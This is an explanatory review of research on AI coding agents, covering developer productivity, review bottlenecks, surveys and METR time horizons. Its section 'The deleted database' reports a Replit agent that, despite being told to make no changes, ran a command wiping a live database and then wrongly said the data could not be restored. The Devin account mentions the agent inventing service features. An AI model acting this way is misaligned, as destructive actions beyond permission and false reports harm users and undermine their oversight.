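The outcome might be different if the agent can also do the repairs. Balepur and colleagues took the agent away for the second task, but most users will still have one, and current agents are much better at finding bugs than one running on GPT-4.1. Some professional teams already rely on agents for repairs. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term *comprehension debt* for code that developers accept before they can safely explain, change and maintain it. One developer in the study described the usual response to a bug: "people cannot understand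 the code, so we let AI inspect it". The team then runs its tests to see whether the repair worked.

This can go on for a long time if the tests are good and the agent remains available. It works less well when the tests don't cover the fault, because a person then has to notice that the program is doing the wrong thing and describe the problem to the agent. The students who used the agent could probably have done that, since they predicted the effects of changes to their page as well as anyone.

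Explaining the code is harder to delegate to an agent. A student may have to answer questions about it in an oral exam, and a programmer may have to tell a client why the software charged a customer twice. An agent can draft the explanation, but someone who doesn't understand the code cannot tell whether the draft is right.

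## From code written to software released and used

The laboratory comparisons of assistants and agents ended once the code worked, but most software has to be reviewed and released before anyone else can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through those later stages. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of code changes by about 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%. More new apps also appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

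### Commits, pull requests and releases

The data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A *commit* is a set of related changes that a programmer saves with a short description and can later undo. A *pull request* is a proposal to add one or more commits to the main version of a project. Other people can inspect it, ask for revisions, and accept or reject it. A *release* is a numbered version of the software, packaged for people to use.

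For example, a programmer who adds a waiting list to a clinic's booking program might make six commits and put them into one pull request. The clinic's staff would see the waiting list only when the next release comes out, perhaps along with four other changes.

Autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, helps only with writing code. Interactive agents such as Claude Code also make changes across several files, and autonomous agents go further by delivering a finished pull request. Demirer and colleagues studied two autonomous agents, GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex. They acknowledge that the distinction between interactive and autonomous agents is not sharp, since people can use products such as Codex either way.

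### Matching each adopter with an earlier developer

Busy programmers may be more likely to try a new tool, so their output could rise after adoption for reasons unrelated to the tool. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues used a *matched event study*. They paired each adopter with a developer who had never adopted the tool, had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks, and was active on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 may have been using AI privately.

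They then calculated how much each person's weekly output had changed from that person's earlier average, and subtracted the match's change from the adopter's. If an adopter goes from four commits a week to eight (up 100%) while the match falls from four to 3.6 (down 10%), the estimated effect for that pair is 110%. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed.

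These figures average each developer's percentage change, so people who code very little have a large influence on them. If one developer goes from one commit to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%.

Commits by autonomous agents added 105% to the output of the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.3 commits a week, and 7% to that of the most active quarter, who had averaged about 20. That is about 0.3 extra commits a week for the first group and 1.4 for the second.

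### What autonomous agents added at each stage

The table shows how much each kind of tool added, as a percentage of what developers produced before adopting it. The totals are simple sums, rounded.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
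| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 30% |

For commits, the running total is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with all three. No group of developers in the study went through all three steps. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, and the others come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

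Autonomous agents account for nearly half of the total gain in pull requests but only about a fifth of the gain in commits, partly because they are built to deliver their work as pull requests. The pull request count also includes those the developer later rejected. The 14% rise in projects is probably a better measure of how much more people got done, although it counts any project a developer worked on, finished or not.

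Autonomous agents cannot publish releases themselves, so they add nothing separate to the total for releases. The drop from 180% for commits to 30% for releases therefore compares three kinds of tool with two. Without the autonomous agents' commits, the drop is from about 145% to 30%, which is still very large.

However, the 20% figure for interactive agents may include some of the autonomous agents' effect. Judging by the sample sizes, about three-quarters of the developers behind that figure had adopted Codex or GitHub's autonomous agent. These developers used both kinds of agent, and their releases counted the same whichever agent had written the code. Among Codex adopters, releases rose by only 0.2%, give or take about eight percentage points, even though they and their agents opened far more pull requests. Claude Code adopters published 29% more releases. The two groups may have differed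 in skill or in the kind of software they wrote, so this is weak evidence about which tool helps more.

### Doubts about the estimates

The estimate for autonomous agents has no comparison group. Demirer and colleagues counted everything the agent committed as a gain, because it had committed nothing before adoption. If a developer hands over a bug they would otherwise have fixed by hand, the autonomous-agent column goes up and the interactive-agent column, which measures the developer's own work, goes down. The sum of the two is still right, but the 34% does not measure how much output a developer would lose by giving up autonomous agents and keeping interactive ones.

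To check whether adopters were simply having a busy period, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid plan with extra features, had no clear long-term effect. Adopting Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, was associated with 23% more commits and 12% more releases. Docker may itself help people publish software, so these figures are an upper limit on the bias. If the bias were that large, the interactive agents' effect on releases would fall from 20 percentage points to about eight, and autocomplete's effect of ten points would disappear. The agents' effect on commits would still be large.

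The release figures also come from a much smaller group of people. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers needed developers who had published something in the 11 weeks before adoption, and only about 12% of agent adopters had. The figures therefore exclude anyone who used an agent to publish their first program. Developers who publish regularly may also be more active, and active developers gained less in commits as well. This probably does not explain the whole drop, because Demirer and colleagues found it among both more and less active developers.

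A count of releases also doesn't measure what each release contains. If agents double the number of new features a team builds, but the team still releases monthly, its users gain while the count stays at 12 a year. The 30% could therefore be too low as a measure of what users received, while the 1,628% for lines of code is far too high.

### The bottleneck model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a *bottleneck* model. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with more work, such as checking a change and fitting it into the project. If AI speeds up the first stage but people do the rest at their old pace, much of the extra code has to wait.

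How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, so extra buses are useless without extra drivers. The researchers estimate that the elasticity for software is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

A simplified version with a single stage shows what this means. Let *x* be the amount of AI-produced work, hold human effort fixed at 1, and give the two equal weights. Output is then

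(0.5*x*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.5)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. At *x* = 1, output is 1. At *x* = 2, it is 0.5625<sup>−1/3</sup>, or about 1.21, so doubling the AI's work raises output by 21%. As *x* grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches 0.5<sup>−1/3</sup>, or about 1.26. If human effort doubled too, output would double.

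The equal weights are only for illustration. The weights that best fit the data are about 0.75 for the earlier stage's output and 0.25 for human effort.

| AI-produced work | Output with equal weights | Output with the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | +21% | +43% |
| Ten times as much | +26% | +59% |
| Unlimited | +26% | +59% |

Going from lines of code to a release takes five such steps, and each reduces the remaining gain. With the fitted weights, doubling the code raises releases by about 8%, and even unlimited code raises them by less than 10%. Doubling the number of pull requests raises releases by about 25%, because only two steps remain. In the model, tools therefore help more when they take over more of the steps. An autonomous agent that produces sound pull requests should help more than an autocomplete that speeds up typing.

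The measured 20% rise in releases with interactive agents exceeds the ceiling for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues think this kind of gap suggests that agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. This seems plausible, since they found the same gap for files, commits and pull requests.

The exact value of 0.25 deserves less confidence. The researchers estimated it from autocomplete alone and assumed that every stage works the same way. Autocomplete's gains fall from 228% for lines to 36% for commits and 10% for releases. Docker, which doesn't write code, shows a similar decline, from 183% to 23% and 12%. Some of the decline may therefore come from how the measures behave when a developer becomes more active rather than from a human bottleneck. The model also holds people's effort at each stage fixed, but a programmer who spends less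 time typing can spend more time reviewing. The researchers call the model highly stylised and the calculation suggestive.

### More apps, but no more use

A release can go unused, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google Play had been shrinking for years, but new apps there recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

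The researchers then added up how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, counting ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google Play and Chrome. The totals stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

This is good evidence against a wave of popular new apps. The figures don't quite establish Demirer and colleagues' other conclusion, that the extra apps did not serve many people by suiting their particular needs better. If the number of new apps per month rose from 40,000 to 100,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 14,000. So more apps may have found a small audience even though the typical new app did worse.

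App stores also don't cover everything people make with agents. A shop owner may build a stock tracker that is useful to three employees but never publish it, so it adds no downloads. The researchers note that their data leave out such internal software. They also cannot tell whether the new apps were worse or people had no more time to try them.

The figures on developers end in March 2026, and better models have probably changed them since. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the research, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers expect better AI to ease the later bottlenecks too.

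### Longer reviews inside companies

Company records can show more directly where work is delayed. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that used Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. The researchers compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it or never did.

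Adopting coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The earlier assistants raised them by 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. These effects are smaller than those on GitHub, probably because a firm's average includes employees who hardly used the tools.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects that teams marked complete. Neither rose significantly after agents arrived. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%, so finished work almost certainly grew less than the number of pull requests. But the study could easily have missed a gain of 5% or 10%. The tasks had not become longer either, judging by a model that predicted how long each would take.

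Meanwhile, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review was the bottleneck. A queue alone would not cause a larger share of changes to need revision, so the increase suggests that agents produced more code for people to check and that more of this code had problems.

### Review as a cost to other people

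So far, total user time has meant the time of the person who uses the agent, but in a team someone else often checks the work. Suppose a programmer needs two hours to write a change and a colleague needs half an hour to review it. With an agent, the programmer produces three changes in the same two hours, or one every 40 minutes, and feels three times as fast. But the colleague now spends 90 minutes reviewing instead of 30. Counting both people's time, each change takes 70 minutes instead of 150, so the team is only about twice as fast.

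These numbers are invented, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers tracked 802 developers until April 2026. By then, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI and cannot say how much of the rest came from AI.

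The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by giving more of the work to automatic reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
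| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers were doing at least as much in total as before. With about three times as many pull requests, the number that received a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They received more comments but no more rounds of revision. This differs from what Chen and Stratton found, and may mean that reviewers took longer to understand the code rather than that the code was worse.

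The company's developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes after people began reviewing less, and they did not have to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes unusually often. This is mildly reassuring about automatic review. But these measures mostly catch problems that appear quickly, and the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. They also consider the company close to a best case for AI, because it set no spending limits and had many new projects.

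Work began shifting to reviewers before autonomous agents existed. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's open-source projects after the first preview of Copilot in 2021, when it was only an autocomplete. Less active contributors produced more code, while the most experienced ones reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. The extra work for reviewers therefore seems to come from the amount of code that AI makes possible, whether or not an agent worked alone.

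Autonomy can still make the problem worse. A developer who watches an interactive agent sees some of the work before passing it on, but one who forwards an autonomous agent's pull request unread leaves all the checking to a colleague. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code written by agents.

### Projects that already used AI

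While Demirer and colleagues looked at developers' output, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, measured how whole projects changed after coding agents began sending them pull requests. They split the projects into 401 with no visible earlier use of AI and 117 that already used AI code editors such as Cursor, and matched both groups with similar projects that had not adopted agents.

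| Average change after agents arrived | No visible AI before | AI editor before |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agents thus sped up projects that were new to AI, but brought little or no clear gain to those that already used it. Of these comparisons, the one for projects already using AI is closest to the choice facing someone who already has a less autonomous tool. But the estimates for these projects are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for commits runs from about 14% fewer to 23% more, so a useful gain remains possible.

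The projects with AI editors were also larger and more popular. They may have accepted agents' changes more cautiously, which could explain the difference even if earlier AI use had no effect. Some developers in the projects counted as new to AI were also probably using it already without leaving a trace.

These results may be compatible with the GitHub study, in which autonomous agents increased pull requests by 72%. If an agent takes over changes that people would otherwise have made, the agent's count rises while the project's total stays the same. The GitHub average also gives great weight to people who code rarely. For the most active quarter of developers, autonomous agents increased commits by only 7%, close to the 3% that Agarwal and colleagues found in projects with AI editors.

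The results on quality are more worrying, because code complexity rose in both groups, including the one that gained no speed. The complexity score goes up when code has more branches and nested conditions for a reader to keep track of. Warnings rose by a similar amount in both groups, though the increase in the smaller group was too uncertain to be statistically significant. A project could therefore end up with code that is harder to maintain and little extra output.

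In the projects with AI editors, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agents may have increased it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. People who use the software will notice the added complexity only if it leads to more faults or slower repairs, which the study did not measure.

### Laxer review without agents

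*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same changes appeared among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, so the arrival of agents in a particular project does not seem to have caused them.

With agents, developers wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer, their testing improved somewhat, and the amount of coding they did stayed stable. Longer descriptions are not necessarily better, since a language model can produce one in seconds, but none of these results suggests that developers became lazy.

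AI could still be partly responsible despite this result. Developers in the comparison projects could have used chatbots or AI editors that left no sign in the project. Review habits may also spread between projects, because many programmers work on several. The company with the doubling target introduced automatic review of pull requests for everyone at about the same time, including colleagues who used no AI. Comparing those colleagues with AI users would therefore have shown no effect on review, even though the large volume of AI-written code was a major reason for the change.

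Reviews got faster in Awan's study but slower at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Volunteers on an open-source project can approve a change with little scrutiny or ignore it, while a company accountable to its customers may insist on revisions. The effect on reviewers probably depends on how much errors matter to each project and who has to deal with them.

### A smaller gain is not a loss

None of these studies shows that users would have been better off if agents had worked less autonomously. On GitHub, adopting AI tools had a positive average effect at every stage, including releases. A team that doubles its pull requests and publishes 20% more releases still gains additional software, though much less than one would expect from its pull requests. However, the extra reviewing and AI use could cost more than that software is worth. At the company with the doubling target, spending on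 Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

These studies compare people, firms or projects before and after they adopted a tool. To show that autonomy caused a loss, a study would have to vary only the agent's autonomy. The closest evidence comes from projects that already had AI editors, where code became more complex without a clear gain in speed. But these projects were not compared with similar ones that used the same agents and required approval for each step.

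## What users report in surveys and field accounts

Commit and release records don't measure whether people feel better off with agents or how much they trust the work. In surveys, most programmers say AI helps them, but only about 7% trust it with important decisions, and most rarely or never let an agent run unsupervised. Some surveys, including the largest, group agents with other AI tools, so the satisfaction they report is weak evidence about full delegation. First-hand accounts describe full delegation directly, but people are more likely to publish accounts of disasters than of routine use.

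### The fall in reported time savings

Atlassian, which sells project management software, surveys developers every year. In 2025, 68% said AI saved them more than ten hours a week. In 2026, the share was 26% according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), or 25% according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026).

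This apparent collapse is hard to interpret because the two surveys differ. In 2025, Atlassian and the polling company Wakefield Research surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, according to Atlassian's *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 survey covered a little over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders worldwide. The 68% figure also counted time saved with generative AI across the entire working week, not just on code, according to Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025). If developers in 2026 were thinking mainly of coding, they would naturally report fewer hours.

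The same series had jumped the other way a year earlier. The share of developers who reported that AI saved them any time rose from 38% in 2024 to 99% in 2025, according to Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*. AI tools did improve a lot in that year, but working habits don't usually swing this much in both directions, so changes in the question wording or the mix of respondents probably explain part of the swings.

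The ten-hour threshold may also exaggerate the fall. If the hours saved follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three hours, a drop from 68% to 26% above the threshold means that the average fell from about 11.4 hours saved to 8.1, which is still a full working day each week. Some developers may also have changed their baseline. Someone who has used AI for two years, for example, may compare this year's tools with last year's rather than with working by hand.

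According to Inside IT, 87% of the 2026 respondents agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster, but 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-written code. About half said that meetings and searching for information held them up, which a coding tool does little to change. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, according to InfoQ. That fits the company records in which checking moved to senior people.

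Inside IT reports that 72% of the survey's respondents agreed there was more friction in software development than before AI, while InfoQ reports that 28% saw noticeably less. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the 72% may overstate the increase in friction by including everyone who saw little or no change.

### Faster work and more valuable work

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about speed and value separately because saving time matters less if people spend it on things nobody needed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

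In its questions about value, METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would have to hire to replace them. A third question was what fraction of the value came without AI. METR intended this fraction to correspond to the answer in months, so that somebody who said "two months" should also say "half". The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people find it hard to put a number on this.

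Task substitution probably explains the gap between speed and value. Deng found it in METR's transcripts, where people did some extra work only because AI had made it easy. Agents that work alone probably make this more common, because starting another task takes the user so little effort.

These are still people's impressions. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR found others through its own contacts and on X. It paid about 70% of the participants, $200 each on average. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Looking back, the median respondent estimated their March 2025 gain at 1.3 times, around the time of METR's first trial, in which developers felt faster but worked more slowly.

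METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. It found two others' descriptions of what their agents could do hard to believe. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thinks this person had gained more in quantity than in value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the earlier trial.

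Respondents who used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in value than those who did not. This is the closest the results come to measuring the effect of autonomy, but it is weak evidence because people with the most to gain from an agent are also the most likely to adopt one. METR also asked what permissions respondents give their AI tools and how they review the output, but has not yet analysed those answers in detail. Evidence that people who grant the same tool more permissions also report more value would be much more informative than the overall medians.

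### Trust that depends on checking

The largest recent survey of programmers is the *Developer Survey 2026*, run by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. It received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust the output from AI tools or AI agents in their workflow.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
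| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 87% figure shows very little about whether trust in AI has grown, because the answer options changed after the 2025 survey. The figure combines the four answers that express some trust, and Stack Overflow calls it a huge increase from 31% the year before. The 2025 survey offered a scale from high trust to high distrust, so someone who now says they trust AI when they can easily check it could have chosen "somewhat distrust" then without having changed their mind since.

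The checking that the 48% describe is sensible, and roughly what calibrated trust requires of users who can't predict when the agent will be wrong. But it limits what they can delegate, because some work is hard to check. A chart is easy to verify if the data are at hand, but it is hard to notice that sixty people are missing from a customer list. The surveys cannot show whether people actually check, and users in several of the experiments accepted plans and code they had barely read.

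The kinds of work people give to AI support the same conclusion. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who use AI in their work use it to write code in areas they already know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake reaches customers immediately. The survey question covers types of task, so a programmer who asks a chatbot why a server crashed counts in the 20% even if the AI changed nothing on the server.

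Still, 62% of respondents view AI favourably, as do 71% of daily users. But Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that the respondents are volunteers, whom Stack Overflow reaches mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. Even simple comparisons between years are shaky because, as Our World in Data also notes, Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use in 2026, from AI tools in "your development process" to AI tools or agents at work, and stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession.

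### What people let agents do alone

A smaller Stack Overflow survey, announced in an open invitation titled *Human input needed* (2026), asked readers where they sat on "the spectrum of autonomy". About 1,100 people responded in April 2026. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block agents from making unapproved system changes.

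"Autopilot" could mean twenty minutes of editing or a whole night of unattended work, so two people with the same habits might answer differently. The answers still suggest that full delegation was a minority practice among programmers in spring 2026, even though 59% of respondents used agents at work and 37% did so daily, up from 31% and 14% in the 2025 annual survey. The share who used no AI-assisted tools also rose, from 14% to 21%. The two surveys may therefore have reached different kinds of people, and the growth in agent use may be somewhat larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

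Users seem to be cautious mainly because they worry about accuracy. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports that 82% of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of agents' information and 77% about security and privacy. Both worries were slightly more common in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, at 87% and 81%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Yet 70% of the agent users in that survey said agents saved them time on certain tasks, so many people evidently find agents useful even while worrying about their mistakes.

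Companies that already run autonomous agents are more willing to let them act without human review. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked people at such companies whether they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automatic tests alone. In August 2026, 56% already did so or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, 2026). A company is unlikely to rethink its release process in a month, so much of the 19-point fall may come from differences in who answered. The figure also combines practice with plans, so the share that had removed the human reviewer could be much lower than 56%.

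For work outside programming, Microsoft and MIT Technology Review Insights asked 300 specialists in AI, data and cloud computing to rate their confidence in agents on 101 tasks. The average was 64 out of 100, and 30 tasks scored above 70. Confidence was highest for predictable, draining work such as producing routine reports, which is a plausible place to start delegating. However, Microsoft sells agents, and an accountant who has to sign the report might be less confident than these specialists. The ratings also measure confidence, not how often agents complete the tasks.

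### Users who kept delegating

Some people delegate a lot to agents and are happy with the results. Temporal, whose software helps keep long-running programs and agents from failing, commissioned Qualtrics to survey agent users in the United States and the United Kingdom in spring 2026. Among the 554 respondents in Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026), the median ran five agents, and 91.1% said agents had improved or revolutionised their productivity.

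Everyone in that sample was using agents at the time, so it excluded anyone who had tried one and given up. The 91.1% describes people for whom agents worked well enough to keep using, not the chance that a new user will become one of them. Even in this group, 41.1% ran into problems at least daily. This need not contradict the reported gains, because someone who runs five agents all day can have a problem every day and still benefit overall.

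Interviews give a better idea of how people come to use agents. For GitHub's *The new identity of a developer*, researchers interviewed advanced users who had begun with autocomplete, moved on to chat, then to editors with built-in AI, and finally to several agents in parallel. GitHub says these users gradually became willing to delegate more. Developers at the earliest stage expected the AI to be right the first time and went back to working without it when it wasn't. The engineers in Atlassian's *How AI is changing developer workflows* had gone furthest, using agents for most of their implementation work and spending their own time writing prompts and reviewing the output.

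These people probably learned which tasks to hand over and how to check the results, which would raise their success rate and reduce their repair work. Their work may also have suited agents from the start because it had good tests and depended little on unwritten knowledge. GitHub and Atlassian sell AI coding tools and chose to interview enthusiasts, so the interviews can show that lasting gains are possible, but not how common they are.

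People's stated willingness to pay for AI tools is another sign of lasting value. The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because a model estimated the salaries and some participants offered more than their estimated pay. The figure also covers all AI tools, so a person might pay that much for the chat window and nothing for the autonomous mode.

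### A month with Devin

The best-known early test of full delegation by outside users comes from Answer.AI, a small research company. In January 2025, Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, about Cognition's coding agent, which then cost $500 a month. Users sent Devin a task in a chat message, and it worked alone on its own computer until it had a result.

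Devin started well, copying data from a Notion database into Google Sheets after reading both services' documentation and guiding the user through the access settings. Over the month, however, the three gave it 20 tasks, of which 14 failed, three succeeded and three had unclear results. In one failure, they asked it to put several applications on a hosting service in a way that the service did not support. Devin spent more than a day on attempts that could not work and invented features that the service didn't have. A person watching could have stopped it much sooner.

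Flath said that Devin's code looked close to finished, so he started adjusting it, but he had to change more and more until starting from scratch would have been easier. The team also found no pattern that would have let them predict which tasks would succeed.

Three successes in 20 is a success rate of 0.15, or 0.3 if all the unclear results count as successes. At those rates, with the invented timings from the spreadsheet example, delegation would take between 67.5 and 79 minutes on average, compared with 60 by hand. The three men were skilled programmers who could do most of the tasks themselves, so they had little to gain from a slow agent. A beginner might have valued the three successes more but struggled more with the 14 failures.

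Devin and its competitors have improved greatly since then, so the 14 failures are a poor guide to what a current agent will do. Users may still find it hard to know beforehand which tasks are safe to hand over, because a more reliable agent also gives them fewer failures to learn from.

### The deleted database

Six months later, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, whose users can create software by describing it in chat. He posted about the project daily on X. He left the programming to the agent, and after several problems he told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent ran a command anyway that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

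Lemkin learned what had happened by questioning the agent, which replied that it had acted without permission and that the data could not be restored. But when he tried Replit's rollback function, the records came back. The repair took little effort, but a user who believed the agent might never have attempted it.

The instruction to change nothing was given in a chat message that nothing in the product enforced. Lemkin thought he had reduced the agent's autonomy, but its permissions had stayed the same. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode for planning without changing the code. Both measures limit what the agent can do, however it interprets its instructions.

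Headlines about the deletion rarely mention that Lemkin kept building with Replit. Stories like this one show that a failure is possible and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens. If one session in 100,000 destroyed data and people ran a million sessions a day, ten people a day would lose data, and it would take only one with a large audience to make the news. The other 999,990 sessions would go unreported, whether they went well or just wasted half an hour.

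### Continued use of consumer agents

Repeat use of an agent could be a better guide than anecdotes or opinions, because people who got nothing from it would presumably stop using it. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and fills in forms for the user. The Information, a technology news outlet, later reported that weekly users had fallen steeply within months. The drop doesn't show how many of the first users kept using it.

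People may have stopped using the agent for reasons other than poor results. Many people try a new feature once out of curiosity. At launch, most paying subscribers could make only 40 requests a month, which discourages regular use. In October 2025, OpenAI released a web browser, Atlas, with its own agent mode, so people who switched to it might have disappeared from one count while delegating as much as before. Readers could tell these explanations apart only if OpenAI published how many people returned after trying the agent, what they used it for, and whether those who left had got what they asked for.

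Growing use at work does not necessarily mean that agents save time. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 60% of developers said their company treats AI use as a sign of productivity, according to Inside IT. These developers have a reason to keep an agent running even on days when it saves no time.

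## What laboratories measure when they measure autonomy

The best-known figures on agent autonomy describe what agents do, which may not match what users gain. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an agent can complete alone, Anthropic's usage data show how long its coding agent runs before stopping, and the Remote Labor Index counts freelance projects that agents finish as well as a professional would. None of them includes the time users spend instructing the agent and checking and repairing its work. METR also built its measure largely to anticipate dangerous capabilities, not to advise users.

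### METR's time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. To estimate it, METR has models attempt a large set of mostly software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that a person needs:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

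Here *h* is the horizon at 50% success, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

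A 27-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The agent itself may need far fewer hours. A user who wants more reliable results has to give it shorter tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. These figures imply a slope of about 0.81, which the table applies to a model with a 27-hour horizon only as an illustration.

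| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 27 h |
| 80% | 25 min | 4.9 h |
| 90% | 9 min | 1.8 h |
| 95% | 4 min | 44 min |

Only the first two figures for GPT-5 come from METR, and a newer model's curve may be steeper or shallower. The lower rows also depend heavily on the shape of the formula. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that shape. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the AIs. If that holds for GPT-5, it would do little better on a 4-minute task than on a 25-minute one, so the table's 9 and 4 minutes are probably too high.

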